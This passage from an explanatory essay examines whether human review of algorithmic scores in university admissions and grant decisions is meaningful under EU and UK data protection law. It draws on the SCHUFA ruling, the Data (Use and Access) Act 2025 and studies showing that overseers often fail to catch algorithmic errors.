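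Suppose a company scores 1,000 applicants for a European university and gives 500 of them a low score. If admissions officers reject 490 of those 500, they seem to be acting as the bank did, so the score may well count as a decision, regardless of who signs the rejection letters. If the officers instead admit 200 of the low-scoring applicants because of their essays and circumstances, the score clearly does not determine the result.

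But officers can agree closely with a score without relying on it. A university that admits one applicant in twenty will reject nearly everyone with a low score even if no officer sees the scores. In the 2022 admissions experiment, admission rates rose steadily with the score, yet showing officers a different score made little difference. To measure how much its own officers rely on the score, a university could hide it for a random half of the low-scoring files. If officers reject 98% of these applicants either way, the score probably has little effect. If they reject 80% without it and 98% with it, the score is changing the outcome for 18 in every 100 low-scoring applicants.

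An office can also depart from scores often without helping the applicants who most need it. Suppose officers reject 300 of the 500 applicants with high scores, because places are limited, and admit only 2 of the 500 with low scores. They have departed from the score in 302 of 1,000 cases, or about 30%, but have still rejected 99.6% of the applicants with low scores. The university should therefore report departures separately for low and high scores.

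The ruling is harder to apply to a university that builds its own model. The CJEU emphasised that the case involved three parties and that the bank lacked the information OQ wanted. A university with its own model has both the score and the power to decide, so this gap need not arise. A court might then ask more directly whether the officer played any real part in the decision.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

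Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as fully automated when nobody played a meaningful part in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

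Since the change, a British university no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, but it must tell people about significant ones and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For example, a university would need applicants' explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use their disability records in an automated admissions decision.

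The Act does not define "meaningful". For the intelligence services, however, it exempts decisions from the equivalent rules if a person merely has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. This different test suggests that a university needs more than an officer who could have intervened.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is revising its guidance and issued a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. An article for employers published by Chambers explains that the human reviewing an automated decision must be able to influence it before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The draft is needed because ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human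 involvement inconsistently.

An admissions officer with the authority to overrule the software may still not be meaningfully involved if they have too little time to use it. An officer who approves 300 rejections in an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is too little to read an essay. Spending ten minutes on each file would probably count as meaningful involvement, even if the officer agreed with the software every time. A regulator would learn more from how long officers spend and what evidence they read than from how often they override the software.

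CRANE's call for research proposals opened after the new rules began. Its AI rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, so those rejections seem to have had no meaningful human involvement. Whether the safeguards applied also depends on how far the decisions used personal data, such as applicants' career histories, and on whether losing a grant of up to £50,000 counts as a significant effect.

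| Law | Question it raises about a tool | What a person's involvement changes | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Is it meant for a use on the high-risk list? | Very little about its classification | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Does its score largely determine the outcome? | Can take the case outside the article if the person does not draw strongly on the score | Now |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Is a person meaningfully involved? | Takes the decision outside these rules | Since 5 February 2026 |

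### Whether overseers catch errors

Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, reviewed 41 human oversight policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two flaws. First, people generally cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the promise of this oversight nevertheless makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. Vendors and agencies can also escape responsibility by blaming the person who had the final say.

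*Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but made the resulting decisions less accurate. The 292 participants made predictions online and could use a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when those recommendations were least accurate.

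The participants were not necessarily careless, since the worst recommendations may have been for cases that would have misled them anyway. If a student has excellent grades and then fails for reasons not in any record, a person and an algorithm will both predict success, and the person will see nothing to correct. An adviser who has met the student might know better. The participants were also not professionals deciding about somebody in front of them, and the child welfare workers mentioned earlier were better at resisting wrong scores.

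The result should still concern a university that would never let a tool reject applicants on its own but accepts it because officers will check its decisions. Suppose the tool would wrongly reject 100 strong applicants a year and officers catch 20 of these mistakes, leaving 80 applicants without places. If officers working without the tool would have wrongly rejected only 60, the university has made its admissions worse while believing it had added a safeguard.

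Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. A public review would then decide whether they may adopt the algorithm. A university could produce this evidence by planting errors, as in the Greek experiment.

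His criticism applies less strongly to the AI Act than to data protection law. Human oversight is one of several requirements under the AI Act, and a provider that adds a person must still meet the others. In Britain, by contrast, the new safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. If an officer reads a file properly but is misled by a wrong score and rejects the applicant, the applicant has no right under these rules to contest the decision.

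### Appeals and responsibility

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A student also needs somebody who can hear an objection, give reasons and change the decision. A person reviewing an appeal is also more able to spot errors than one watching a stream of recommendations, because the student can point to the error and supply facts the software never had. For example, a reviewer may not know that a risk score is wrong until the student explains that last year's failed exams followed a parent's death.

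This reply is convincing, but it supports a different kind of oversight. The reviewer needs time, access to the original evidence and the authority to reverse the outcome, and should not be the person who made the first decision. A human officer decided Adelphi University's misconduct case, but the same officer also handled the appeal, and the student had to go to court to be cleared.

The people who can correct the tool must also bear responsibility. An admissions officer can explain why they rejected one applicant, but usually cannot change a model that undervalues everyone from a certain kind of school. If the university blames only the officer, the model will undervalue those applicants again next year. The SCHUFA ruling partly addresses this by placing duties on whoever produces the score.

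Appeals help only people who know they have something to contest. An applicant whom software ranked near the bottom may receive an ordinary rejection letter and never learn about the ranking. The university can find errors in such rankings only by checking cases in which nobody has complained.
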